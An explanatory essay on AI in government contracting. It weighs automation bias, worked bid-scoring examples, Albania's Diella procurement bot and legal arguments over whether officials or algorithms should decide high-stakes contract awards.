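# Overreliance on automated judgements in public administration, and the case for human discretion in government contracts

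## How governments award contracts and where AI comes in

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and building works by governments. It amounts to about 13% of gross domestic product in the member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Procurement officials have always relied on other people's work, such as engineers' reports, legal opinions and credit checks. Some of that work now comes from artificial intelligence (AI), as a summary of a long bid, a warning about a supplier, or a score. Officials who run social programmes receive similar advice about who should get a benefit and whose payments should stop.

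People disagree about how far officials should rely on such advice, and they tend to mix the question of whether officials defer too much to the software with the question of whether the officials' own judgement would have been better. An official who signs whatever the software proposes may still make better decisions than a colleague who works everything out alone.

### The life of a contract

A contract starts when an agency identifies a need, for example when a transport agency decides that a town should have a bypass. The agency's engineers write the specification, and its buyers list the factors they will use to compare bids. The agency then invites bids, evaluates them, awards the contract and manages it, often for years, until the contract expires or the agency renews or terminates it.

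In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets the rules for federal buying. Under its *Subpart 15.3* (2026), which covers competitions with negotiated terms, the head of the agency is responsible for choosing the contractor, but the legal authority to make the choice normally belongs to the contracting officer, who also awards the contract. The official with this authority, called the "source selection authority", appoints an evaluation board with technical, legal and contracting expertise. The board reads and rates the bids and reports to that official, who chooses the winner.

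The UK government's *Bid Evaluation Guidance Note* (2021) recommends that at least two evaluators score each bid independently. A moderator who does not score the bids then chairs a meeting where the evaluators agree on one score and record their reasons. They may not simply average their scores. The World Bank's *Rated Criteria* describes a further precaution for projects the bank finances, in which evaluators score the technical proposals before anyone opens the envelopes with the prices.

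Rules govern much of how agencies award contracts. Evaluators may judge bids only on the factors that the agency announced, and price has to count in almost every competition. Officials have discretion over the rest, meaning the freedom to choose among several lawful decisions, and how much they have depends on the purchase. For a standard item, the agency can buy from the cheapest bidder who meets the minimum requirements. FAR's *Subpart 15.1* (2025) allows this method only if, among other conditions, comparing the technical proposals takes little or no subjective judgement. When differences in quality matter, officials make a best-value tradeoff, judging whether a better bid is worth its higher price.

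American contracting rules are moving towards more discretion. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, instructed staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, to start following a rewritten text on 3 November 2025 in place of the codified one. Contracting officers may now negotiate with whichever bidders they consider "best suited for further negotiation", whereas the older text directed them to all of the most highly rated. The rewrite is part of a wider overhaul that the White House budget office, OMB (2026), has begun to turn into formal rules, with two more packages to come. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) predicts that, under the overhaul's looser planning rules, officials will need training and new decision-support tools to use their wider judgement consistently,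 so more discretion may bring more software into their decisions.

Officials still use discretion after they award a contract. When a supplier misses a milestone, the contract manager can talk to the supplier, demand a correction plan, withhold payment or start planning for termination, and usually has no formula for choosing among these options.

### A close call between two road bids

A hypothetical contract for a bypass shows the limits of the rules. The agency announces that quality will carry 60% of the final score and price 40%. It uses the Asian Development Bank's standard formula (ADB 2025). The agency multiplies each bid's quality score, out of 100, by 60%. For price, it divides the lowest price by the bidder's price and multiplies the result by 40, so the cheapest bid gets all 40 points.

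| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 million | $44 million |
| Quality score (out of 100) | 78 | 85 |
| Weighted quality (78 or 85, × 0.60) | 46.80 | 51.00 |
| Weighted price (40 ÷ price in millions, × 40) | 40.00 | 36.36 |
| Total | 86.80 | 87.36 |

Bid B wins by 0.56 of a point and costs $4 million more. Two conscientious evaluators can easily differ by a point, and if B had scored 84 for quality instead of 85, its total would be 86.76 and A would win.

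The choice of formula matters just as much. The UK government advises caution with relative price scoring of this kind and suggests, among other alternatives, dividing each price by the quality score. On that measure A costs about $513,000 per quality point and B about $518,000, so A wins with the same prices and the same evaluators. Under relative scoring, a losing bid can also change which of the other firms wins. Suppose B had scored 84 for quality and was narrowly behind, and a third firm then bid $34 million with a quality score of 50. The third firm would finish well behind both, but its low price would cut A's price score by 6 points and B's by about 5.5, which is enough to put B ahead of A.

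The total also doesn't show where B's extra seven quality points came from. The World Bank's *Rated Criteria Examples and Evaluation Approach* (2023) lists sample criteria for construction works, including how the bidder would handle risks to the completion date, how much other work it has, and how it would verify recycled materials. If B earned the points with a convincing plan for building through the flood season, while A's crews are tied up on two other roads, $4 million may be cheap. Many officials would hesitate to pay that much for better paperwork on recycled content, even though the scores would be the same.

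Legal systems differ in when officials exercise judgement. A US deciding official compares the bids themselves and may use any rating method as an aid. The official must explain in writing why the benefits of a more expensive bid merit the extra cost, but FAR does not require a figure for those benefits. British officials must follow the method they published. The UK government's *Guidance on Assessing Competitive Tenders* (2024), written for the Procurement Act 2023, describes the aim as finding the "most advantageous tender", and officials have most of their discretion over what that means earlier, when they set the criteria and weights. This is why the 2021 guidance recommends trying the formula on dummy bids first, and suggests publishing an optional extra stage for bids that finish within a set margin of each other.

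Software could produce the table above instantly and without arithmetical errors, but the agency would still need a reason to spend the $4 million.

### What the software does at each stage

AI tools differ in how much of this work they take over. Some organise information by extracting, sorting or summarising it, and leave the conclusion to the reader. Others recommend an action by producing a score, a ranking or a warning. A tool decides when the action follows without an official's choice. Even software without AI can do this, as when a bidding website rejects a file that arrives a minute late.

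Most of the AI products on the market serve the early stages of procurement. The OECD cites a 2023 survey of procurement platforms in which 54% of the AI-based solutions supported planning before the tender, 31% the tender itself and 4% the supply phase that follows, while 11% covered the whole cycle. These are shares of what vendors offer, so they are weak evidence of how much governments use each kind. *AI in public procurement*, a July 2026 review by the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that promotes open contracting data, lists 37 government tools. The list comes from the organisation's own staff and contacts and mixes pilots with systems in daily use. At least one of the tools, a chatbot in El Paso, Texas, is no longer active.

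Drafting is a common use of AI in contracting. Murray City, Utah, has tried using language models, AI systems that read and write text, to prepare requests for proposals. Tempe, Arizona, is piloting a tool that generates the description of the work, the qualification questions and the evaluation criteria. Writing the description may be only clerical help, but evaluation criteria can shape the result before any firm has bid, as they did in the bypass example.

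Compliance checks are more clear-cut, since someone can usually look up the right answer. GSA has a tool that finds federal technology solicitations and checks whether they include adequate accessibility requirements.

Screening for collusion, where firms secretly agree who will win, has some of the longest track records. South Korea's competition authority scores tenders on signs such as the number of bidders, the pattern of prices and how often the same firms win, and investigators use the scores to decide where to look. The Open Contracting Partnership reports that over seven years the system led to fines nearly 40 times its maintenance costs. In Brazil, a tool named Alice checks federal purchases for about 40 types of risk. According to the OECD, it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, or about one for every 940 purchases. Its alerts between 2019 and 2022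 led officials to suspend or cancel tenders worth around €1.5 billion. These figures measure activity and don't show how many alerts were wrong or how many bad tenders passed without one.

Rigged tenders are presumably a minority, so even an accurate tool can flag more honest tenders than rigged ones. The OECD cites research in which algorithms detected collusion with 81–95% accuracy. Suppose that 50 tenders in 1,000 are rigged, and that a tool classifies 90% of the rigged ones and 90% of the honest ones correctly. It will flag 45 rigged tenders and 95 honest ones, so about two flags in three will be false. An investigator can still use this list to choose which files to open, but an official who rejected every flagged bid would mostly be punishing honest firms.

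Governments have been slower to use AI to rate bids. The closest example among the 37 cases is South Africa's National Treasury, which uses scoring algorithms to evaluate suppliers on their competence and the country's criteria for Black economic empowerment. Estonia's procurement chatbot answers routine questions and was deliberately not given the power to make decisions. The OECD warns that a system trained on skewed data might favour certain bidders, and would do so across many competitions before anyone noticed, whereas a biased human evaluator assesses one bid at a time.

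San Antonio, Texas, is testing a tool that extracts renewal dates and payment terms from existing contracts and checks them against city policy, after estimating that it had missed about $135,000 in savings from untracked renewals and discounts. GSA generates risk profiles of suppliers and updates them as new information arrives. Contract managers have some experience with algorithmic advice, because commercial credit scores have been produced this way for years. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Sourcing Toolkit Section 3* (2026) tells them to use such scores to corroborate other analysis and never as the sole measure, since the accounts behind the scores can be out of date.

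A tool's label does not reliably show how much influence it has. A summary that leaves out a bid's main weakness can sway the board as much as a low score would. If nobody has time to examine a recommendation, it is in effect a decision.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it adequately, even when other evidence contradicts it. The idea comes from the 1990s, when psychologists studied how pilots used automated cockpit aids. Researchers later ran experiments with public officials.

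An error of commission means acting on wrong automated advice. For example, a checking tool wrongly flags a road builder's bid as missing a safety certificate, and the evaluator excludes the firm without opening the annex that contains it. An error of omission means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, three supposedly competing bids contain the same unusual spelling mistake, but the collusion screening tool raises no alert, so an official who would once have compared the documents does not do so. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because there is no faulty alert on file for an auditor to trace.

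The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, or rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than one's own judgement. For example, a contract manager might ignore a forecasting tool because it was badly wrong about one bridge, even though it predicted cost overruns better than the manager did on the last twenty projects. The OECD cites a finding that procurement managers are mostly sceptical of AI because they believe that a buyer's skill lies in negotiation and rests on unwritten knowledge. Whether this scepticism is aversion or good sense depends on how reliable the tool is for the task.

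People also copy unchecked work from one another. To illustrate price per quality point, the UK government compared a bid of £80 scoring 40 points with one of £100 scoring 50, and printed the result as 1.2 instead of 2. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance repeated the error when it reproduced the example in July 2026.

### What makes a contract high-stakes

Such slips do little harm when an office is buying chairs, but far more when a contract runs for a long time, is expensive to reverse, and affects people who are not parties to it. Contracts for bridges, hospitals and the computer systems that pay benefits have all three features. Price is only a rough guide to the potential harm. ADB treats contracts of $10 million and above as high value when it sets weights, but a much smaller contract for software that checks benefit claims can do more harm than a large order of vehicles. The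 Northern Ireland Department of Finance classes contracts as Gold, Silver or Bronze by how critical they are, and wants the finances of every Gold and Silver supplier reviewed at least once a year.

Reversing an award is difficult even where the law allows it. An authority in Northern Ireland can temporarily run a failing supplier's service, but it needs a new competition to appoint a permanent replacement. A supplier that won with an unrealistically low price may cut costs or press for changes to the contract, and by then the authority is in a weak position to refuse. The US government can end a contract for its own convenience and settle with the contractor. Under the proposed rules described in Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, contractors would have 90 days instead of a year to submit their settlement proposals, and audits of the settlements would become optional.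 These changes may speed up the paperwork, but they would not help a town left with a half-built bridge.

A losing bidder can ask for an explanation and challenge the award, but patients and benefit claimants took no part in the competition and cannot switch to another supplier if the choice turns out badly.

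## The view that algorithms should decide

Some reformers want algorithms, rather than officials, to make many decisions about government contracts. They argue that bidders can bribe or threaten an official, that two honest officials often treat the same case differently, and that agencies have too few skilled people to examine every file. They add that simple statistical rules have a long record of predicting at least as well as experts.

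Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister since 2013, argues in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals, whereas Albania is a country of cousins where everyone knows someone. His argument applies even if most officials are honest, because an honest evaluator whose cousin owns one of the bidding firms is in an awkward position even if nobody mentions it. A sympathetic column, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2025), adds that powerful people can ignore an adjudicator who resists them.

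The volume of procurement strengthens the case for letting algorithms decide. Albania ran 5,766 procurement procedures in 2025, according to European Commission figures in Tv Klan's *Nga privilegjet e investitorëve strategjikë te pastrimi i parave*. Auditors can examine only some of these closely, while software can run the same checks on all of them.

### Noisy experts and steady formulas

Honest officials also disagree with one another. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price identical risks. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%, as when one asks for $9,500 and the other for $16,700.

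The average squared error of a set of judgements equals the square of their bias (the average error) plus the square of their noise (the standard deviation of the errors). Suppose officials' cost estimates are 2% too low on average and scatter by 5%. Their average squared error is 4 + 25 = 29. A formula that is always 4% too low has twice the bias but no noise, so its average squared error is only 16.

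Noise matters most in close competitions. In the bypass example, Bid B beat Bid A by 0.56 of a point. Suppose one evaluator's quality scores vary randomly around the figures in the table, independently for each bid, with a standard deviation of 3 points. After the 60% weighting, the gap between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so A wins about 41% of the time, depending on who reads the bids. Where people keep the decision, Kahneman and his co-authors recommend remedies such as averaging independent evaluations, but averaging four only reduces A's chance of winning to about 33%.

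A fixed formula applied to fixed inputs would pick the same winner every time, but that winner might be the wrong one. A different formula, such as dividing price by quality, would pick A just as consistently. Not all software is this consistent, since a language model can rate the same bid differently on different runs.

Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with statistical rules at tasks such as predicting which parolees would reoffend or which students would do well. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) collected 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology. The rules were clearly better in nearly half of them, and the experts in only eight.

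A rule can even outperform the people it copies. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) fitted simple formulas to the diagnoses of 29 clinicians, and the formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians. Each formula applied a clinician's usual weighting of the evidence without the day-to-day inconsistency.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has made the legal case for using such systems in government. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai argue that the systems should be compared with officials as they are, with their fatigue, prejudices and faulty memories. Critics often object that nobody can see how an AI system reaches its answer. Sheena Thompson of the consultancy EY replies, in Public Finance's *Machinery of government* (2026), that nobody can see inside an official's head either. An official can at least give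 reasons, though these may not be the real ones.

Coglianese's support is conditional. In remarks reported by DESIblitz, he calls wider government use of AI inevitable, and desirable where systems can outperform people against clear criteria. He also expects some countries to move too fast and risk a catastrophic failure. He would advise a government to start with a process for public input.

### Albania's virtual minister

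Albania promised to act on these arguments. In January 2025 its National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital systems, put a chatbot named Diella on the government's online portal to help people obtain documents. On 11 September Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet with responsibility for public procurement. The bot would award all public tenders, according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025). Brussels Signal (2025) reported that ministries would hand over the choice of winners "step-by-step".

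Diella never legally became a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution reserves cabinet posts for natural persons. The president's decree left Diella off the list of ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Fortune (2025) reported that opposition members banged on their desks when Rama played a video of Diella's avatar in parliament on 18 September, and that the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition also asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and suggested the programmer.

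By October the plan looked much narrower. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) lists four stages at which Diella was to help: drafting the terms of reference, defining the eligibility criteria, setting price limits and verifying bidders' documents. The list does not include scoring bids or choosing a winner. A procurement expert would review Diella's recommendation at each stage.

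Rama also later described the system more modestly. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said at the launch of a start-up platform, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. He added that the government had not delegated final decisions to Diella.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed the director of AKSHI and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. By August 2026 the prosecutors had charged both women but had not indicted anyone in the case, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The contracts under suspicion do not cover Diella's development.

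The government continued with the project. In March 2026 Rama said that the modernisation of procurement through AI had to be complete by 2027, as NOA's *Prokurimi publik me inteligjencë artificiale, objektiv për vitin 2027* (2026) reported. In November he presented a new model of centralised procurement. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. Diella is to assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates. It is also to oversee the writing of specifications, calculation of spending limits and evaluation of bids.

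Rama said at the same presentation that the government was ready to start building this system. Local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, and the World Bank had approved them, he said in Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. A second AI system, named Gjoni, will handle some of the procurement work. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama promises that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. He says the process will not be closed off on Diella's screen, contrary to early talk about the project.

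No public evidence shows that Diella has scored a bid or chosen a winner in any tender. In October 2025 DW found no sign that it had a real decision-making role. Three months later Lara Jakes of The New York Times reported that it was helping citizens with online services and would "soon" summarise bids, in an article republished as *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*. Public Finance, however, wrote in January 2026 that procurement duties had been passing to Diella since September, and Jakes cites a German think tank that credited it with making procurement decisions more impartial. Neither claim comes with an example of a tender, and both are hard to reconcile with Rama's statement ten months later that work on the system was about to start.

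Rama says that ministers no longer have anything to do with tenders, which are now handled by a specialised public body, the Central Purchasing Operator. He also says that direct negotiations without a published notice fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If these claims are right, Albania removed a good deal of discretion by reorganising its officials and tightening its rules, before any algorithm judged a bid.

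### Where favours enter a tender

The Albanian prosecutions concern human decisions but suggest how much a scoring algorithm could have prevented. On 16 November 2026 the special prosecutors sent Belinda Balluku, a former deputy prime minister, to trial in a separate case involving contracts worth about €400 million. They allege that officials tailored tender requirements to companies chosen in advance, according to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial*. She has denied wrongdoing, and the law presumes all the defendants innocent.

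The allegations about AKSHI are similar. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors suspect the agency's former heads of favouring firms through unlawfully set criteria. They also suspect members of the group of kidnapping a technology entrepreneur and threatening to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen tenders. Scoring bids with software that cannot be bribed or threatened would not have protected him, because the alleged target was a competitor rather than an official.

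A requirement tailored to one firm can make an honest evaluation useless. Suppose the specification for a road tunnel requires bidders to have completed two tunnels of at least five kilometres in the past three years, and only one firm in the region has done so. The algorithm will correctly reject all the others without bias, and the favoured firm will win.

Albania's figures also suggest that scoring offers less room for favours than the other stages. The European Commission found that officials used best-value criteria in only 5.5% of procedures, with price dominating the rest. When the cheapest eligible bid wins, there is little subjective scoring for an algorithm to replace. In 2025, about 23.5% of tenders, and 29% of high-value ones, went to a firm that was the only bidder, which left nothing for an algorithm to rank. A lone bid can be honest, and Rama points out that the EU's own rate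 is higher, at 32.3%.

People would also control the algorithm and its data. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch argues that a system nobody can audit would suit corrupt officials very well. Colluding with a bidder is normally risky, but someone could alter the code or plant misleading training data and leave no trace. AKSHI, whose former heads face the tender charges, controls Diella. Nobody has produced evidence of tampering, and the investigation shows at least that prosecutors can pursue the agency's leaders.

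Supporters of automation have a good argument that it would make favouritism easier to detect. Today a firm seeking a favour can look for a pliable official across thousands of tenders a year, and auditors have to examine each tender separately. If all tenders used the same scoring rule, the government could publish it and auditors could check it once for all of them. Auditors could also rerun a bid under a different company name to see whether the score changed, which is difficult to do with a human evaluator. Software could help earlier in the process too. If it proposed standard eligibility criteria for every road contract, an official who added an unusual tunnel requirement would have to do so openly. Three of the four stages in Albania's 2025 plan come before the bids, so in this respect the plan was better targeted than the slogan about awarding all tenders.

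The reply is convincing only if the government publishes the rule and lets outsiders test it. DW reported in October 2025 that Albania had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership told reporters that there had been "very little transparency" about what the AI was presenting. A losing bidder can recalculate the result of a published formula on paper, but Diella is an adapted version of an OpenAI language model, and publishing its instructions would not let anyone work out by hand why it preferred one bid. The manual checks Rama has promised would help, but the state would need officials skilled enough to redo the evaluation.

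Auditing the scoring rule once also leaves each project's specification unchecked. Someone still has to write one for every bypass, because routes, soil and traffic differ. A common system carries more risk, because whoever controls it can influence every tender at once. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI in a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power.

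The argument from corruption is therefore strongest for standard goods with several bidders, where a central body sets the criteria and independent auditors can test the software. Many agencies already buy such goods from the cheapest bidder who meets the requirements, and they hardly need AI to do so.

### Predicting delays and pricing them

Meehl and his successors could test whether experts or statistical formulas predicted better because the outcomes eventually became known, such as whether a parolee reoffended. Some contracting decisions have outcomes that can be checked in the same way, such as whether a supplier goes bankrupt or finishes late. An agency can record the forecasts of its officials and its software and later count the errors. If the software is consistently more accurate, an official who prefers instinct is probably doing the public a disservice.

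Even here the evidence is harder to collect than it was for parole. An agency learns how the winning firm performed, but not how the losers would have built the same road. It may also award contracts for only a handful of comparable bypasses in a decade, too few to train or test a detailed model. It has better evidence for forecasts about late invoices or routine deliveries, because it handles thousands of each.

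Other decisions depend on what the outcome is worth. Suppose reliable software estimates a 30% chance that the bypass will open a year late under Bid A and a 10% chance under Bid B. B costs $4 million more and reduces the risk by 20 percentage points. If the bids are otherwise equal, B is worth the extra money only if avoiding a year's delay is worth more than $20 million to the town ($4 million ÷ 0.2). The software can supply the two probabilities, but the value of avoiding the delay depends on how much people mind another year of lorries in the high street. Shopkeepers, hauliers and taxpayers may disagree about this without any of them being mistaken.

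A defender of automation can answer that the government should settle this figure in advance and apply it to every road. Coglianese and David Lehr, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), point out that a machine-learning system needs a precisely stated objective, so those in charge have to say what they want. This is an advantage over an official who weighs delay heavily in one tender and ignores it in the next. British authorities already do something similar when they publish criteria and weights before seeing any bids.

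But it remains a political choice, and accuracy statistics cannot show that $20 million is the right figure or that every town should use the same one. Training the software on past awards would not avoid the choice. Like Goldberg's formulas, the software would apply the past evaluators' preferences more consistently than they did. If those evaluators had favoured their cousins' firms, it could learn to favour them too.

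## The view that AI should advise and officials decide

Software can forecast how late a bypass will open, but somebody has to decide what another year of lorries in the high street is worth. On a second view of how to divide the work, an official with legal authority should make that choice, using any analysis that AI can supply. The argument has four steps:

1. High-stakes contracts raise considerations that no criteria fixed in advance fully capture.
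2. Weighing those considerations is a public choice, and an authorised person must answer for it.
3. A person can answer only for a judgement that they understood and could have refused.
4. AI may therefore inform the decision but may not settle it.

Answering for a decision here means giving the reasons for it and taking the consequences if those reasons were bad. Someone who accepts all the evidence in favour of statistical rules can still believe that an official should choose between the two road bids, because the argument does not depend on officials forecasting better than software.

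### What the published criteria leave out

Paris and Esmail, writing from Malta, concede in *Analysing the potential pitfalls of “AI-judication” in Public Procurement* that a checklist may work well enough for most tenders. But they argue that evaluators also need to know about supply problems and local markets, especially in a small economy. Software will take these into account only if someone has entered them and ranked their importance. Suppose only two firms near a bypass can lay asphalt, and one will close if it loses the contract. If it closes, next year's road repairs will attract only one bidder. A member of the evaluation board may well know this, even though the published criteria don't mention it.

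In 1980, the political scientist Michael Lipsky described a similar gap between rules and cases. He studied "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who deal with the public directly and have substantial discretion, and argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) quotes this passage and gives the example of the Dutch student grants office before it had computers. Officials there estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department decided that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education. The officials noticed things that no form would have recorded, but some of those things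 should not have affected their decisions.

Procurement law gives evaluators much less room than this, because they may judge bids only on the announced factors. An evaluator who quietly added points to keep a local asphalt firm in business would be breaking the rules, and a rival that had designed its bid around the published criteria could fairly complain. An agency that cares about the local market should say so before it invites bids. Gaps in the criteria therefore mainly justify discretion when officials plan a contract and write the criteria, and when they manage the contract after the award.

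In other areas of public law, courts have objected to criteria that are too rigid. In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024), Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona, describes the British doctrine against "fettering" discretion. An authority may adopt a general policy, but it has to listen to anyone who argues that their case is different. He also cites a 2015 judgment in which Spain's Supreme Court annulled part of a decree on medicine prices. The statute had given officials discretion over price revisions, and the decree had replaced that discretion with automatic arithmetic based on a single parameter. The same objection would apply to a program that did the arithmetic, although the case did not involve AI.

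Even published criteria need interpreting. No formula can judge whether a plan for building through the flood season is convincing. A language model can at least offer an opinion, because it can read the plan, and it can take the asphalt firms into account if someone mentions them. The gaps in the criteria are therefore a good reason not to replace officials with a formula, but a much weaker reason not to replace them with a language model. The case for keeping officials has to rest mostly on the need for someone to be accountable for the decision.

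### Who answers for the choice

Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines four possible grounds for a right to have a person decide one's case:

- People might decide more accurately.
- The individual might have a better chance to take part and to hear reasons.
- The state might owe everyone a reasoned decision about their own circumstances.
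- Automation might give governments and large companies too much power over individuals.

Huq finds that none of these supports a general right. On accuracy, he cites Flint, Michigan, where pressure from residents led the city to give up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes and return to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate. On power, he doubts that scattered individuals could use such a right to correct an imbalance between themselves and the state. He takes the fear of machines seriously, and recounts how an Arkansas woman's application for housing assistance failed because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious person investigated and found the mistake. But he would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that does not rely on flawed training data, meets the industry's usual performance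 standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

Huq's doubts hardly apply to the bypass contract. He writes about decisions that give benefits to individuals or coerce them, and he limits the case for machines to high-volume decisions with plenty of past data. He would exclude machines where there is no measurable outcome to predict or where the decision involves an ethical judgement. Deciding whether a better flood plan is worth $4 million of public money is largely an ethical judgement. Huq and the defenders of the official can therefore agree about the bypass while disagreeing about a routine benefit claim.

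The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets Huq as calling for better decisions, whether by humans or machines, and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the existing European right has failed on every count, from accuracy to individual dignity, and proposes other legal ways to foster human agency. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the grounds on which lawmakers have justified new human rights. A right to a human decision might therefore win recognition even if Huq is correct that the philosophical arguments for it fail.

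An organisation can also answer for things none of its leaders decided. A transport minister answers for thousands of decisions she never saw. An agency could answer for its scoring software in the same way, by publishing how it works, correcting its mistakes and compensating the firms it wronged. A court can order an agency to repeat a tender whether a clerk or a program made the error.

This comparison with a department assumes that somebody with the authority to make the choice made it. Bovens and Zouridis explain how automation can undermine that assumption. The Dutch grants office's first computers, installed in the mid-1960s, only stored files and printed decisions. As computers took over more of the work, the office had to turn more of its officials' assessments into formal rules. Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a "screen-level bureaucracy", in which officials enter each case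 into fixed templates. In the "system-level bureaucracy" that follows, software handles the cases, and discretion moves from front-line officials to the system analysts and software designers who turn the law into code. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) still consider "system-level bureaucracy" the right description of organisations that once employed masses of front-line staff.

In the bypass example, a programmer who deducts two points for each month of expected delay has decided for the town how much another month of lorries matters. Paris and Esmail call the programmer an absent and uninterested party. A losing bidder does not know who the programmer is, and no law gives a software supplier's employee the authority to set the town's priorities.

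An agency can correct this by having an authorised official approve the weights before anyone uses the software. That is probably enough for office chairs, because one official then answers for the rule and nobody needs to reconsider each order. So the need for an answerable person does not always require a person to decide the contract. It does require one when officials cannot sensibly settle the choice until the bids arrive, for instance because Bid B offers a way of protecting the site from floods that nobody at the agency had considered.

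### Signing what someone else worked out

Officials regularly sign reports they could not have written themselves. An official who awards a contract for a road bypass probably cannot redo the hydrologist's flood calculations. If people could be held responsible only for decisions whose every step they understood, nobody could be held responsible for the decision to build a modern road, even if no AI was involved.

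A more reasonable standard is independent judgement, meaning that the official has reasoned through the decision and can explain it, even if she used others' analysis. She needs to know the flood report's conclusions, the assumptions behind them, and what finding would change her decision. She can telephone the hydrologist to ask about an assumption, or commission a second opinion. She can easily meet this standard with a published scoring formula, because she can change a weight and see how the total changes. She can also question a language model about its rating of a bid, but its answers may not describe what produced the rating. People's explanations can be unreliable too, but a hydrologist who gives a misleading one puts their career at risk.

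Understanding a recommendation also takes time. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to speed up rulings on unemployment benefits "from three hours to five minutes". An AI tool would analyse the hearing transcripts and evidence, and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign the decision if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise the document, and the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy.

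Nevada's referees would have the authority to refuse, but refusing would mean a redraft and an inquiry, while agreeing would take only a signature. Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, and the department could reduce the imbalance by also investigating a sample of agreements. Giving a referee five minutes for a case that used to take three hours is harder to defend, because the likely result is nominal review, or human sign-off without the time, information or authority to change the result. Some officials may not mind this. Ponce Solé cites the scholar McCann, who expects public servants to be tempted to hide behind a machine's decision instead of facing their responsibility for it. Other critics think that individual reviewers would fail even with more time, and would prefer that institutions check the system.

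The conclusion that AI may inform a decision but not settle it is also less clear than it looks. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case that Huq discusses, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a judge may consider a computer-generated risk score, but not as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. In a close case, however, almost any advice can change the result. A single quality point, for instance, would have changed the winner of the bypass contract. Advice that could never change a result would be useless, so the rule cannot depend on how much difference the advice made. It makes more sense to require that the official was free to decide otherwise and can give her own reasons for the choice.

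### A power to reject, or a reserve of humanity

Lawyers who want officials to decide disagree about what the law should forbid. The moderate form of the view allows software to produce a decision as long as a human can confirm or reject it. The strong form requires a person, rather than software, to make some decisions. If a buyer lets software pick the winning bidder, checks the result properly and clicks "confirm", this satisfies the moderate form but not the strong one, because the buyer supervised the choice without making it.

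Spanish scholars call the strong form of this view a *reserva de humanidad*, or reserve of humanity. Ponce Solé defines it as a human decision to exclude AI from certain areas because its use there would be incompatible with the rule of law. He compares it to the Spanish rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers, since their protected status helps them resist political pressure. He would reserve every discretionary decision for people but let them use AI for support. Osborne Clarke's *AI and public procurement in Spain* (2025) reports that the idea is beginning to take hold in procurement.

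Ponce Solé gives several reasons for reserving decisions for officials. A program with preset rules cannot consider what makes a case unusual. Statistical systems lack the empathy officials need to understand a person's situation. He adds that machines cannot make abductive inferences, the educated guesses people use to explain incomplete evidence. People also have a right to a hearing before an authority decides against them, and a right to reasons, which he thinks an opaque system cannot provide.

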